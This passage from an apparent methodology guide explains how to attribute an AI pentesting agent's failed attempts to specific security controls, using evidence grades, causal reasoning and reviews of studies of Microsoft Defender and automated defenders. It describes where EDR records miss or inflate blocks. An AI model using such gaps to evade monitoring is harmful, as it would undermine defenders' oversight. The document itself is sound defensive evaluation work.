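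To tell whether a control was enforcing, the evaluator needs to know its mode at the time of the attempt. Some controls have a mode between blocking and auditing. For example, attack surface reduction rules can run in warn mode, which lets the user override a block. Microsoft lists event 1129 for such an override, so an evaluator who treats 1129 as a block record will credit the rule with stopping an action that the user allowed.

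The agent's output can help evaluators spot a log record that has been matched to the wrong attempt. If the tool received "access denied" from the server within a tenth of a second, the request reached the server, so a firewall record of a dropped connection at that moment probably belongs to another connection. Evaluators can collect the expected message for each control when they test it before the run.

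Records rarely settle whether the attempt would have succeeded without the control, though they can show that success was likely. For example, the evaluator may know that the credential was valid, that the account had the necessary rights and that the same action worked on a similar machine. Repeating the attempt with the control off gives a better estimate.

Some scoring systems don't allow a verdict of "unresolved", even when two causes fit the records equally well. In ZERO-APT, a language model acting as the defender reads the system logs and reports whether it sees an intrusion, and a judge agent then picks a winner every round. This suits a contest between an attacker and a defender, but the defender's report is a detection, so the attacker may lose a round because of it even though a command ran unblocked.

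### Grades of evidence

Two verdicts that name the same control can rest on very different evidence, so evaluators should record a grade with each one.

| Grade | Evidence | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A block record that matches the attempt on a strong key, such as the connection or the process, and an error message that fits | Named control |
| 2 | A matched block record, but the match depends on weaker keys such as account and time, or the agent's output is missing | Named control, marked "probable" |
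| 3 | No block record, but other records show that the control was active and rule out the main alternatives | Named control, marked "inferred" |
| 4 | An alert, a block record that shares only its time with the attempt, or an error message with several possible causes | Unresolved |
| 5 | The agent's opinion alone | Unresolved |

Grade 3 ranks below grade 2 because it depends on the evaluator having thought of every alternative. Controls that don't log what they block cannot score above grade 3. If a summary counts only grades 1 and 2, Credential Guard will score zero however many credentials it protected, while a firewall that logs everything will look like the best defence in the range. Publishing the count for each grade avoids this.

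Several pieces of weak evidence do not add up to strong evidence if they share a source, such as ten timeouts from one switched-off server. Contrary evidence can also outweigh a high grade. A 5156 entry for the agent's exact connection rules out the server's firewall as what stopped the attempt, regardless of what the agent wrote or which alerts appeared nearby.

The other verdicts need equally good evidence. For example, a crash report from the machine that hosts the range's virtual servers is good evidence of a fault in the test environment, but the lack of a better explanation is not.

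### A worked example

In this invented run, the agent works from 10.0.0.5 and has the password for "svc-admin", an account with administrator rights on the file server FS01 (10.0.0.20). The control under test is a firewall rule on FS01 that blocks remote management from office machines but not from the administrators' workstation (10.0.0.8). The evaluators have corrected all the clocks, and their coverage record shows that logging was complete.

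| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58:31.0 | FS01 Security log | 5156, inbound, source 10.0.0.20:5985, destination 10.0.0.8:51877 |
| 14:02:10.0 | Agent's machine | Attempt A: process 4410 connects from 10.0.0.5:50310 to 10.0.0.20:5985 |
| 14:02:10.3 | FS01 Security log | 5157, inbound, source 10.0.0.20:5985, destination 10.0.0.5:50310, filter 71204 |
| 14:02:40.0 | Transcript | "Connection timed out" |
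| 14:09:40.0 | Transcript | Attempt B: a directory query with no value after the server option |
| 14:09:40.1 | Transcript | "Option requires an argument", exit code 2 |
| 14:09:41.2 | EDR console | Alert: unusual logon on WS07 by "sync-job"; action taken: none |
| 14:17:42.0 | Virtual machine host | DB01 stopped: out of memory |
| 14:20:00.0 | Monitoring server | Health check of DB01 failed |
| 14:21:05.0 | Transcript | Attempt C: open a shared folder on DB01 (10.0.0.30) |
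| 14:21:35.0 | Transcript | "Connection timed out" |
| 14:22:10.0 | Transcript | "The firewall is blocking all movement to other servers"; no more tool calls |

**Attempt A** was valid. The password in the tool call is correct, the account has the necessary rights, and the remote management service had accepted a connection from the administrators' workstation less than four minutes earlier. FS01's firewall logged the request, so it reached FS01. The 5157 entry has the same two addresses and ports as the agent's connection, in the reverse order that Microsoft uses for inbound traffic. Event 5157 has no audit version, so the firewall was blocking traffic and not only logging it. In the list of filters that the evaluators exported during the run, 71204 is the rule under test. The timeout is also consistent with a dropped connection. No other control in the range restricts this account on FS01,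 so the logon would probably have worked without the rule. The verdict is that a named control, the firewall rule on FS01, stopped the attempt, with grade 1 evidence.

**Attempt B** was invalid because the command was missing a required argument. The tool exited after a tenth of a second and sent nothing over the network. The alert came 1.1 seconds later, but it concerns a different machine and account, and the EDR software took no action. The verdict is therefore "agent". If the scaffold had removed the argument from a correct command, the verdict would be "tools", so the evaluator should compare what the model wrote with what the shell received.

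Such failures are common enough to form one of the two categories in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), for which two researchers independently classified 200 transcripts of failed attempts. In this category, the agent reasons correctly about the attack but then issues a malformed command or uses the wrong syntax.

In attempt C, DB01 had been down for more than three minutes when the agent tried to reach it, and the monitoring server could not reach it either. The EDR console shows no isolation of DB01. The agent had never contacted DB01 before, so it is unlikely to have caused the crash. The verdict is that the test environment stopped the attempt.

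The agent ended the run with more than half its budget left and without trying a third server that it had found at 13:50. It had evidence of one real block, on one server, and mistook a crash for a second block. The verdict is therefore that the agent stopped the run, with a note that a fault in the range removed one of its routes. The firewall rule still counts as what stopped attempt A, but the run does not show that the rule could keep the agent from its goal. The run is also not a fair test of the agent, which might have continued if DB01 had answered, so the evaluators should repeat it.

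If the evaluators had counted every timeout and every nearby alert as a block, they would have credited the defences with all three attempts.

### The but-for test and actual causation

The last of the six questions is a form of the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. The test gives the right answer for attempt A, which would probably have succeeded without the firewall rule.

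The test gives the wrong result when there is a backup. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. Defended networks have many backups because defenders deliberately layer their controls.

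Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition of "actual causation", the cause of a particular event, that handles such cases. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. To find out whether one event caused another, they change the first event and use the equations to work out what follows. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified the definition. In the simplified version, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

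1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they really had and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If the set in the second condition is empty, that condition is the same as the but-for test. Every event that passes the but-for test is therefore a cause under this definition, but some events that fail the test also qualify.

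*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) applies the same approach to security. It defines when a program's actions caused a breach of a security protocol, so that investigators can hold the right party accountable. Evaluators of defences want to know why a breach did not happen.

### A control that hides another

Suppose a firewall between two subnets drops the agent's connection to a server, and the server's own firewall has a rule that would have blocked it as well. Let N and H be 1 if the network firewall and the host firewall have their rules switched on. Let B_N and B_H be 1 if each firewall actually blocks the connection, and let F be 1 if the attempt fails. The equations are:

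- B_N = N
- B_H = H and not B_N
- F = B_N or B_H

In the actual run, N, H, B_N and F are 1, and B_H is 0 because the connection never reached the server. If we change N to 0, the connection reaches the server, B_H becomes 1 and the attempt still fails, so the network firewall's rule fails the but-for test. But if we change N to 0 while holding B_H at its actual value of 0, F becomes 0, so the rule is a cause under Halpern's definition. The host firewall's rule is not a cause, because changing H does not change F, whatever we hold fixed.

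This works only because the model has separate variables for what each firewall did. With only N, H and F, the two rules would look alike. Halpern and Pearl say that, in general, to argue that one event rather than another was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. In a trial, this might be the side from which a bullet entered the body. Here it is the network firewall's block record and a capture showing that nothing arrived at the server. Without either, the evaluator can say that the attempt met a firewall but not which one.

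The network firewall counts as the control that stopped the attempt, and the host firewall is recorded as untested. The attempt might still have failed without the network firewall's rule, which matters to a company deciding whether to keep that rule. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case in which a fielder catches a ball that would otherwise have hit a wall in front of a window. Whether the catch kept the window safe depends on whether we take the wall for granted. A company that will always have the host firewall can take it for granted and conclude that the network firewall made no difference to this attempt.

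One real pair of this kind is LSA protection and the credential-theft rule that Microsoft calls redundant when LSA protection is on. An evaluator who switched off only the rule would see no change. If the rule blocked the theft when LSA protection was off, switching off only LSA protection would make no difference either. By the but-for test alone, neither control counts as protecting the credentials, and a company that removed both for that reason would leave its credentials exposed.

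Test designers can reduce the problem by using shorter attacks. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE, a non-profit that evaluates security products, tested prevention with several short series of related techniques rather than one end-to-end attack. If a product blocked the start of one series, MITRE could still see how it handled the others.

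### Two controls that act together

Sometimes both controls act and neither hides the other. Suppose a tool needs two connections and opens them simultaneously, each to a different port. The server's firewall blocks one, and the network firewall drops the other. Either block alone would make the attempt fail, so neither passes the but-for test, even though together they stopped the agent.

When either of two blocks would have stopped the attempt alone, Halpern and Pearl's original definition makes each block a cause by itself. Under Halpern's later version, the two blocks together are the cause and each is only part of it, because we would have to change both to change the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts tend to hold both people liable when each of two wrongful acts would have been enough to cause a harm.

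The later version is more informative for a test of defences because it distinguishes a case where either control would have been enough from one where both were necessary. When either would have been enough, the evaluator names both controls, notes this, and counts the attempt once under a joint heading. Counting it once for each control would record two blocks for one failed attempt.

### Controls that faced no real threat

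A control may have been ready to block an attempt that would have failed anyway. In Halpern's example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, unaware that the assassin has decided not to poison it. The person survives, but most people would not say that the antidote saved them.

Attempt B would have the same structure if a firewall rule had been in place to block the directory query. The attempt would still have failed if only the command had been fixed or only the rule had been switched off. In a model with just those two variables, Halpern's definition makes the pair a joint cause, which gives the rule some credit for stopping the attempt. But the evaluator also knows that the rule blocked nothing. If we add that fact as a variable and hold it fixed, correcting the command makes the attempt succeed, so the malformed command is the cause and the rule is not.

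The wrong password behind a firewall is different, because the firewall blocked the connection before the server could check the password. On Halpern's definition, the firewall's rule therefore caused the failure. Under the six questions, the cause is instead the agent, because the attempt was invalid. The questions are meant to credit controls only with stopping attempts that could otherwise have succeeded. An evaluator should still record the block separately, since it shows that the rule works.

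### Blocks that cost time

If a control delays an agent and the run then hits its time limit, the delay caused the run to fail only if it was at least as long as the work that remained. Suppose an agent spends three hours getting round a blocked route, and a 12-hour limit then ends the run before it reaches its goal. If it had two hours of work left, it would have finished in 11 hours without the block, so the block caused the failure. If it had four hours left, it would have needed 13 hours without the block and would have run out of time anyway.

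Even in the first case, the block did not make the goal unreachable, because an attacker with no 12-hour limit would have finished an hour or two later. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case, in which heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May and the forest burns in June instead. The rain delayed the fire but did not cause it. Likewise, the evaluator can say that the control caused the agent to miss the 12-hour limit, and should mention the limit whenever reporting the result.

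Logs show how long the agent spent on the blocked route but not how much work remained. Unless the agent was clearly close to the goal, the verdict is that the run exhausted its budget and the control's contribution is unresolved.

### Agents that avoid a control

An agent that sees security software in a list of running programs may decide to leave that machine alone. The software has blocked nothing, so a block cannot be the cause under the first condition of Halpern's definition. But the software's presence meets that condition, and it may have caused the agent to choose another route.

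If an agent drops a planned action because of a control and never attempts it, the evaluator should record deterrence, separately from the verdicts on attempts. The evidence must show that the control existed, that the agent had seen a sign of it, and that the agent changed its plan in response. If the agent only imagined the control, the evaluator should attribute the decision to the agent. A control in audit mode can still deter an agent.

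In law, a later voluntary act by another person can break the causal chain between a defendant's act and the harm, but only if the defendant did not supply the motive for that later act. By analogy, an agent's decision to turn back does not rule out the control as a cause if the control gave the agent its reason. Deterrence explains why the agent took another route. To attribute the whole run's failure to deterrence, the evaluator would also have to show that the avoided route would have worked.

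### Controls that acted earlier

At 10:00 an agent copies a password. At 11:00 an automatic system changes it, and at 12:00 the server refuses the logon with the code for a wrong password. There is no block record, and the failure looks like the agent's mistake.

The evaluator should ask what would have happened if the control had been off from the start of the run, because a control can act long before the attempt it defeats. Here, the old password would still have worked. Switching the password system off only at 12:00 would not have changed the result, since the password had already changed by then. The verdict is therefore that the password system stopped the attempt, with grade 3 evidence. The system's own log shows the change, and the transcript shows that the agent had copied the old password correctly.

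In a chain like this, the first event can cause the second, and the second can cause the outcome, without the first causing the outcome. Suppose the agent responds to the refusal by trying a second account, which has no rights on the server. The password change caused the agent to use that account, and so it caused the second refusal. But if the first account had no rights on the server either, the agent would have failed with or without the change. Halpern and Pearl reach the same conclusion about a patient whose treatment on Monday prevents a fatal second dose on Tuesday. The absence of that dose keeps the patient alive, but the patient would have been alive without Monday's treatment too. Evaluators should therefore check directly whether the first event caused the final outcome.

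A control can also help stop an attempt by protecting another control. If tamper protection prevents the agent from switching off the antivirus, and the antivirus then removes the agent's tool, only the antivirus leaves a block record for the tool. Both controls are causes, since the tool would have survived without tamper protection. Similarly, when a fighter pilot protects a bomber by shooting down an enemy, Halpern and Pearl count the pilot as one of the causes of the bombing.

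### Limits of the definition

Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about actual causation. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition violate a reasonable principle about backups and redundant causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements, including one by Beckers that treats a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Beckers has also extended the account to models that involve chance, which is useful for agents because a language model may produce a different next step each time in the same situation. Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, so they suit a firewall better than an agent's decisions.

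These disagreements make no difference for most failed attempts, because there is only one obstacle and the but-for test is enough. The choice of variables matters more in practice. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that they have no general theory for choosing variables and that the choice is ultimately subjective.

### Whether ordinary access rights count as a control

Even on a Windows network that nobody has hardened, a standard user cannot open another user's private files or administer a server. When an agent with a standard account gets "access denied", an evaluator could name access rights as the control that stopped it, or say that the agent chose a step that was never going to work.

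The but-for test does not help, because almost any attempt would succeed if every account had every right. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar problem with forest fires. A fire needs oxygen, but we normally treat oxygen as background and look for whoever dropped the match. On Mount Everest, where oxygen is scarce, it might be reasonable to count it among the possible causes. Later versions of the theory, such as *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), include assumptions about what is normal, and a network in which anyone can open anything is not a normal alternative to a defended one.

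Zheng and Zhu's system checks several conditions before an action, including a minimum privilege level, so an agent without that level never makes the attempt. But a company that has removed unnecessary administrator rights would reasonably want to count the refusals that result.

The choice of rule can change the headline result. Suppose an agent makes 60 failed attempts. Firewalls and EDR software block 12 of them. Another 24 fail because the account has no rights on the target. In 9 of those cases, the defenders removed the rights when they hardened the network, and the other 15 are due to Windows defaults. The remaining 24 attempts fail for unrelated reasons.

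| What counts as a control | Attempts stopped by controls | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Security products only | 12 | 20% |
| Products and rights removed during hardening | 21 | 35% |
| Products and all access rights | 36 | 60% |

Each definition is defensible, so evaluators must choose one before the run. If they choose afterwards, they can pick the figure that suits the defence or the agent. Two teams with different definitions will also report different results for identical runs.

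A workable rule is to count a restriction as a control only if it is on a written list with a defined "off" state. For a right that the defenders removed, "off" means giving it back to the accounts that used to have it. For a policy that forbids an account to log on to a server over the network, "off" means returning to the Windows default. A restriction with no sensible "off" state counts as background, and an attempt that fails because of it gets the verdict "the agent". Ideally, the verdict also carries a label such as "no access rights", so that readers who define controls differently can recount these attempts. The label also distinguishes them from mistakes, since an agent often has to try an account on a server to learn what the account can do.

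## What a test with a commercial EDR product found

The rules for assigning a verdict assume that evaluators can tell which control acted. Prinos and Brush tried to identify it in tests with Microsoft Defender XDR. Over nine days in May 2026, an automated attacker attacked their lab 20 times, and two AI models adjusted Defender's settings between attacks. Prinos and Brush wanted a method for comparing AI models that configure defences, so they had to separate what each model's settings had blocked from what Defender did by itself.

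Most earlier frameworks of this kind used open-source EDR software, which follows rules set by its operator. Commercial products also contain automatic systems that the vendor runs and customers cannot inspect. When such a product stops an attack, the customer's settings may not be the reason.

### The lab, the attacker and the defenders

The lab was an extended version of Game of Active Directory, a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. It had three domain controllers, three servers, a Windows workstation and a Linux machine, all hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The machines belonged to three domains in two forests that trusted each other. The attacker had to steal credentials and use the trust between domains to move from one to another.

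The attacker was NodeZero, a commercial program from Horizon3.ai that carries out penetration tests (authorised attacks) without a human operator. A test took one to two hours. NodeZero labels each of its actions as a success, a failure or unknown, and records the type of each failure.

The defenders were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco. They chose from a catalogue of 19 attack surface reduction (ASR) rules and seven other policies, most of which could be set to block, log only or off. In each round, the model picked policies, the software deployed them, NodeZero attacked again, and the model received the results. The model could add only two or three new blocking policies per round.

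Prinos and Brush ran a pair of trials for each of four models. Both trials in a pair started from the same baseline test, with all the policies off. The 20 tests were these four baselines and 16 later tests. In six of the eight trials, the model settled on the same three policies, which were the ASR rule that protects the LSASS process, the ASR rule against remote execution through PsExec and WMI, and LSA protection. The results therefore cover a small part of what Defender can do. Prinos and Brush had also turned off Defender's cloud-delivered protection, because Microsoft can change it at any time.

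### How the pipeline joined the two sides

After each test, the software collected NodeZero's record of its actions, Defender's central tables and some of the Windows machines' own event logs. The campaign produced about 2,388 attacker events and 207,000 Defender alerts. A pipeline of seven steps then tagged and joined them:

1. Label each NodeZero action with its technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods.
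2. Flag each action that succeeded although a deployed policy should have stopped it.
3. Add later consequences, such as the machines and credentials the attacker gained, to the action that led to them.
4. List the Defender policies meant to counter the action's technique.
5. Add the credentials and remote-control programs that NodeZero was using at the time.
6. Classify the action as reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement, privilege escalation or the attack's objective.
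7. Match the action to Defender's records from the same machine, within a time window that allows for late reporting and clock drift.

A flag from step 2 does not prove that a policy failed, because the policy may never examine the variant that NodeZero used. Prinos and Brush cite earlier research in which EDR rules that nominally covered a technique did not necessarily cover the same real attacks.

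Step 7 matches events to alerts by machine and time, which is unreliable when alerts are this common. If the 207,000 alerts were spread evenly over the tests and machines, each machine produced between 11 and 22 a minute. Almost any action would then have an alert close to it in time, whatever had caused the alert. In the joined data, 86% to 100% of events had a matching detection, but only 0% to 15.4% had a matching prevention. The detection figures may reflect the number of alerts more than Defender's ability to recognise an attack.

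The events in those percentages also don't correspond one-to-one with attacker actions. The joined tables for the four baselines contain 9,880 events, about four times as many as NodeZero produced in the whole campaign, probably because the join created several rows for actions with several matches. In one baseline, Defender recorded 111 blocks by automatic containment, yet the joined table shows prevention for 0.0% of 1,475 events. Either the join failed to link those blocks to the attack or the table uses a narrower definition of prevention.

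### Why an ineffective rule can look like an under-reported one

Prinos and Brush compared the two ASR rules with the NodeZero actions that each should counter.

| | Credential-theft rule | Remote-execution rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant NodeZero actions | 370 credential dumps | 66 remote commands |
| Times the rule fired | 55 | 47 |
| Ratio | 15% | 71% |
| Blocks logged within 60 seconds of a matching action | 0 | 0 |
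| Programs that triggered the rule | svchost.exe (38), Azure's own software (4), other system processes (13) | WMI's host process (19), the Windows command prompt (12), NodeZero's programs (16) |

The ratios only divide one total by another. They aren't success rates, because some of the actions probably took place while the rule was off. The paper lists what each model chose in each round. If every setting stayed in force until the model changed it, the credential-theft rule was blocking in 10 of the 16 tests after the baselines, and the remote-execution rule in nine.

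Defender's hourly limit on ASR entries distorts the ratios further. Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity* says that the central tables show only "unique processes seen every hour". Suppose one process tries to read LSASS's memory ten times in an hour. The table will have one entry whether the rule blocks all ten attempts or only the first, so an evaluator who divides entries by attempts will get 10% in both cases.

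The program named in each entry helps to tell these cases apart. Most of the credential-theft entries name svchost.exe, a process that hosts ordinary Windows services. Microsoft says administrators can safely ignore such blocks, so these entries are not evidence that the rule stopped NodeZero. The command prompt and PowerShell also triggered the rule. Prinos and Brush describe everything that triggered it as benign, but attackers use these two programs as well. The parent process would show what had started them.

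The attack did trigger the remote-execution rule. NodeZero's commands had created the 19 WMI processes, and 16 more entries name NodeZero's own programs. The hourly limit may have hidden further blocks, but how many depends on what Microsoft means by a unique process. For commands that each started a new WMI process, the limit would have hidden few blocks if each process counts separately, but could have hidden many if all processes of the same program count as one. An evaluator can test this by harmlessly triggering the rule from two processes of the same program within an hour.

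The hourly limit does not fully explain why neither rule had a block within 60 seconds of a matching action, although Prinos and Brush say that Microsoft's documentation accounts for the delay. Each entry has the time of the first occurrence in the hour, so the limit removes later entries but does not change the time of the one that remains. If NodeZero triggered the rule, one of its actions should have been in progress at that time. The clocks may have been out of sync, or NodeZero may have recorded only the start or end of actions that lasted many minutes.

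Microsoft describes the limit only for the central tables, so event 1121 in each machine's own Defender log might have given a fuller count, but Prinos and Brush did not copy that event from the machines. Even the local log would not have shown how many times the credential-theft rule blocked something, because that rule is designed to leave out reports of duplicate blocks.

In all seven trials in which a model set that rule to block, the model also turned on LSA protection in the same round, although Microsoft advises against using the two together. LSA protection may have stopped some of the credential dumps, so the rule's low count does not mean that NodeZero obtained the credentials.

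### Fifteen failures seen from the attacker's side

Prinos and Brush also started from NodeZero's failures and looked for matching records in Defender's data. They found 15 actions in which the target had fetched NodeZero's program but something had prevented it from running. For 13 of them, Defender had recorded a block on the same machine within 300 seconds. The other two had no such record, and Prinos and Brush conclude that 13% of the interventions were missing from Defender's data.

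That percentage is very uncertain, because two missing out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 38%. The match is also loose. With only six unrelated blocks an hour on each machine, a window of five minutes either side would give about nine matches out of 15 by chance.

The two missing interventions may still be in Defender's other records. Prinos and Brush looked for ASR blocks and blocks by automatic containment, but if Defender Antivirus had removed the program, the record would have had a different name. Antivirus is an obvious possible cause when a program reaches a machine and then fails to start, so an evaluator would want to search its records too.

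The attacker's labels may also be wrong because NodeZero based them on its program failing to run, which a damaged file or an incompatible system could also cause. A matching record that named the program would be much better evidence of an intervention than a record of another block on the same machine within five minutes.

### Operator rules and the vendor's automatic containment

Defender can contain a user account without instruction from the operator. Microsoft calls this function automatic attack disruption, while Prinos and Brush treat it as part of Automated Investigation and Response (AIR). The function combines signals from many sources and acts when it identifies an attack with high confidence. A contained account stays enabled in the directory, so an evaluator who checks only whether the account is disabled will miss the containment.

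The table compares ASR blocks with containment blocks. The last column leaves out blocked remote desktop sessions, so its figures can be slightly lower than the totals.

| Pair and model | Tests after the baseline | ASR blocks | Containment blocks | Containment blocks in the baseline and the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 14 | 794 | 991, then 305 |
| 1, Foundation-Sec-8B | 2 | 12 | 607 | 991, then 303 |
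| 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 762 | 111, then 387 |
| 2, Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 3 | 1,563 | 111, then 86 |
| 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2, then 2 |
| 3, Foundation-Sec-8B | 2 | 6 | 17 | 2, then 12 |
| 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 6 | 36 | 71, then 34 |
| 4, Foundation-Sec-8B | 1 | 0 | 926 | 71, then 924 |

Containment accounts for 4,707 of the 4,758 recorded blocks (about 99%). An evaluator who looked only at the total would credit the models with blocks that came almost entirely from Microsoft's own defences. In the last trial, Foundation-Sec-8B had turned on no blocking policy, and Defender still recorded 926 blocks.

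The 99% figure may overstate how much containment contributed. Microsoft explains that Defender's event table records each action blocked because a user is contained, not the decision to contain the user. If an attacker retries a connection 300 times after one such decision, the table may have 300 entries. The hourly limit, by contrast, can reduce many ASR blocks to one entry, which further inflates containment's share. A separate table, DisruptionAndResponseEvents, lists the containment decisions, so an evaluator can count those and the blocked attempts separately.

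The percentages also depend heavily on how active containment was. In the first pair, Claude's settings produced 14 ASR blocks, which made up less than 2% of the total. In Claude's trial in the third pair, the ASR rules were no more effective, but their five blocks made up 71% of the total because there were only seven blocks.

An ASR rule examines a single action on a machine, such as a program opening LSASS's memory, while containment responds to a pattern of activity over a session. In these tests, containment blocks coincided with lateral movement, data collection and DCSync, in which an attacker asks a domain controller for copies of its password data. Containment may have kept NodeZero from reaching machines where an ASR rule would have stopped it, so a low number of ASR blocks does not measure how well the rules would work alone.

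Account names can help show whether containment stopped an attempt. In every later test where containment occurred, Defender contained essentially one account, "robb.stark", which NodeZero used for its initial foothold. It did not contain the administrator account or the other accounts that NodeZero used. If an attempt with the administrator account failed in the same minute as a containment block on "robb.stark", the timing would be weak evidence that containment caused the failure.

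Prinos and Brush left automatic response at its default, full automation. Turning it off would have isolated the models' contribution but made the test less like an ordinary company's network. Only lowering the automation level can be misleading because, according to Microsoft, containment still occurs without human approval at the "semi" level and can occur even when Defender Antivirus is in passive mode. To exclude a group of machines, the administrator has to select "no automated response".

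### A ninefold rise in two days

The baseline test on 18 May produced 111 containment blocks. The baseline on 20 May, in the same lab with the same Defender settings, produced 991. New types of containment record, for blocked remote procedure calls and remote desktop sessions, also appeared during the nine days. Prinos and Brush take this as evidence that the vendor's automatic layer was changing while they measured it.

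Microsoft changes the layer without any action by the customer. It continuously evaluates its detectors and releases new ones in stages, and it has added automatic isolation of whole workstations. In one incident Microsoft describes, Defender isolated a machine 128 seconds after the first detection. The same attack could therefore get a different response after an update, even if the customer's settings had not changed.

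State left over from earlier runs is another possible reason for the rise. Prinos and Brush had already found that alerts from old runs could make Defender intervene in new ones, but they introduced a full cleanup between runs only after the second pair of trials, so the baselines on 18 and 20 May ran without it. The next two baselines had 2 and 71 containment blocks, and the researchers attribute the drop to the cleanup. If they are right, a build-up of old alerts could have contributed to the earlier rise.

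The cleanup did not remove the variation, however. In the fourth pair, Foundation-Sec-8B's only choice was to leave LSA protection off, so its test used the same settings as the baseline. Containment blocks still rose from 71 to 924. A Microsoft update could have caused the increase, and so could a different attack path, because NodeZero varies the order of its actions and the credentials it reuses. Early containment followed by many retries would also produce a large count.

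Someone comparing one test before a policy change with one test after it could easily mistake this variation for the policy's effect. In the first pair, containment blocks fell by more than two-thirds in both trials after the models turned on their policies. In the second pair, containment blocks rose more than threefold in Claude's trial. Neither change is good evidence about the policies. Measuring their effect would require repeated tests with individual controls switched on and off.

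### How far the findings can be trusted

Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero and has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of EDR reporting. Horizon3 (2025) announced a NodeZero feature that shows customers whether their EDR product blocked, alerted on or missed a test program. The paper recommends checking EDR records against an independent signal from the attacker's side, which NodeZero supplies. The advice is still sound, because the gaps in a product's records can't all be found from those records alone, but the outcome labels in this study also come from Horizon3.ai.

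The study covers one lab, one attacker and one EDR product. Prinos and Brush leave open whether their findings apply to other vendors or to attackers based on language models. The study also has NodeZero's outcome labels instead of an agent's transcript. The labels can show that an action failed, but they contain no written reasoning that might explain why an agent misread an error, avoided a machine or gave up.

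Some of the paper's counts conflict:

- Twenty tests with four baselines leave 16 later tests, as the tables show, but one passage refers to 19.
- One passage attributes 69% of the credential-theft entries to svchost.exe, and another attributes 89% to it.
- The two ASR rules fired 102 times according to the text, but the table of blocks contains 51. The larger total is exactly double the smaller, though counting every entry twice would have made both rules' counts even, and 55 and 47 are odd.
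- The text says that the models deployed both rules in every trial. According to the table of choices, Claude never chose the remote-execution rule in the third pair, and Foundation-Sec-8B chose neither rule in the fourth.

The researchers inspected the data with help from Claude Opus 4.7 and calculated the totals with scripts. The conflicts do not affect the broad finding that containment records far outnumbered ASR records, but they make the exact rates for each rule unsuitable as benchmarks for other tests.

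### Different faults on a larger range

Nyberg and colleagues ran into other problems in their study of automated defenders, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026). Their test network had 37 virtual machines in four subnets, and simulated employees sent email, opened files and used remote desktops. The attacker, Lore, chose its actions with machine-learning models and fixed rules, not a language model. Wazuh, an open-source monitoring program, supplied the alerts and carried out the defenders' commands. Wazuh has no automatic response layer run by a vendor, so the researchers did not have to separate a vendor's actions from the defenders' actions.

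They did have to establish whether those actions had taken place. A defender could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other subnets. The software treated every command as successful, but some never ran, for example because Wazuh's event queues were full. An evaluator who treated one of those commands as proof of a block would have credited a control that was never in force. Shutdowns are hard to confirm because the machine that would have to send the confirmation is the one being shut down.

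In an early version, the network block also cut the machine off from the monitoring servers, so Wazuh received no alerts from it and the defender could no longer see what happened there. On an intrusion range, the missing alerts could look like successful containment even if the attacker was still active on the machine. The researchers changed the block to leave the monitoring connection open.

Events appeared even with no attacker, defender or simulated employee on the range. Most came from Windows processes such as Defender and from the mail server software. To measure false alerts, the researchers recorded the range without an attacker and checked for signs of each attack step every 30 seconds. On average, a false alert for a given step appeared in 1.7% of checks without simulated employees, or about four times in a two-hour test, and in 3.3% of checks with them, or about eight times.

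The simulated employees also interfered with the defences by restarting machines that a defender had shut down. They could originally turn machines on, as real employees can. If the attacker then reached a restarted machine, the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the shutdown had failed. The evaluator could avoid this mistake by checking records of who started the machine.

Lore was faulty for several rounds, and Nyberg and colleagues attributed its poor results to the defenders. They discovered the mistake only when they compared the defenders with one that did nothing, which did very well because Lore was not working. After that, they began each day by running Lore without a defender to check that its attacks succeeded.

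Two other faults lasted for the whole evaluation. An unnoticed setup error left the machine where Lore started without monitoring software. A mapping error prevented the system from classifying any event as an attempt to connect to another subnet, so the defenders' records contained no such attempts, however many Lore made. The researchers could still check Lore's results against its own activity log, which they kept outside the network under attack.

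## Checking verdicts by re-running with a control off

The last of the six questions for reaching a verdict is whether the attempt would have succeeded without the control. Records rarely answer it, but evaluators can test it by restoring a state saved before the attempt and re-running from there with the control off. Reading the records more closely is a weak substitute. *VERSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that reading an agent's record identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened.

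A full check has five steps:

1. Restore every machine, including the agent's own, to the state saved before the attempt.
2. Switch off one control and confirm that it is off.
3. Replay the exact commands from the transcript.
4. Restore the state again, with the same control off, and let the agent continue freely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the control on.

### Exact replay

In an exact replay, a script resends the recorded commands without involving the model. The result shows whether the control made a specific command fail in that state.

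| Control on | Control off | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
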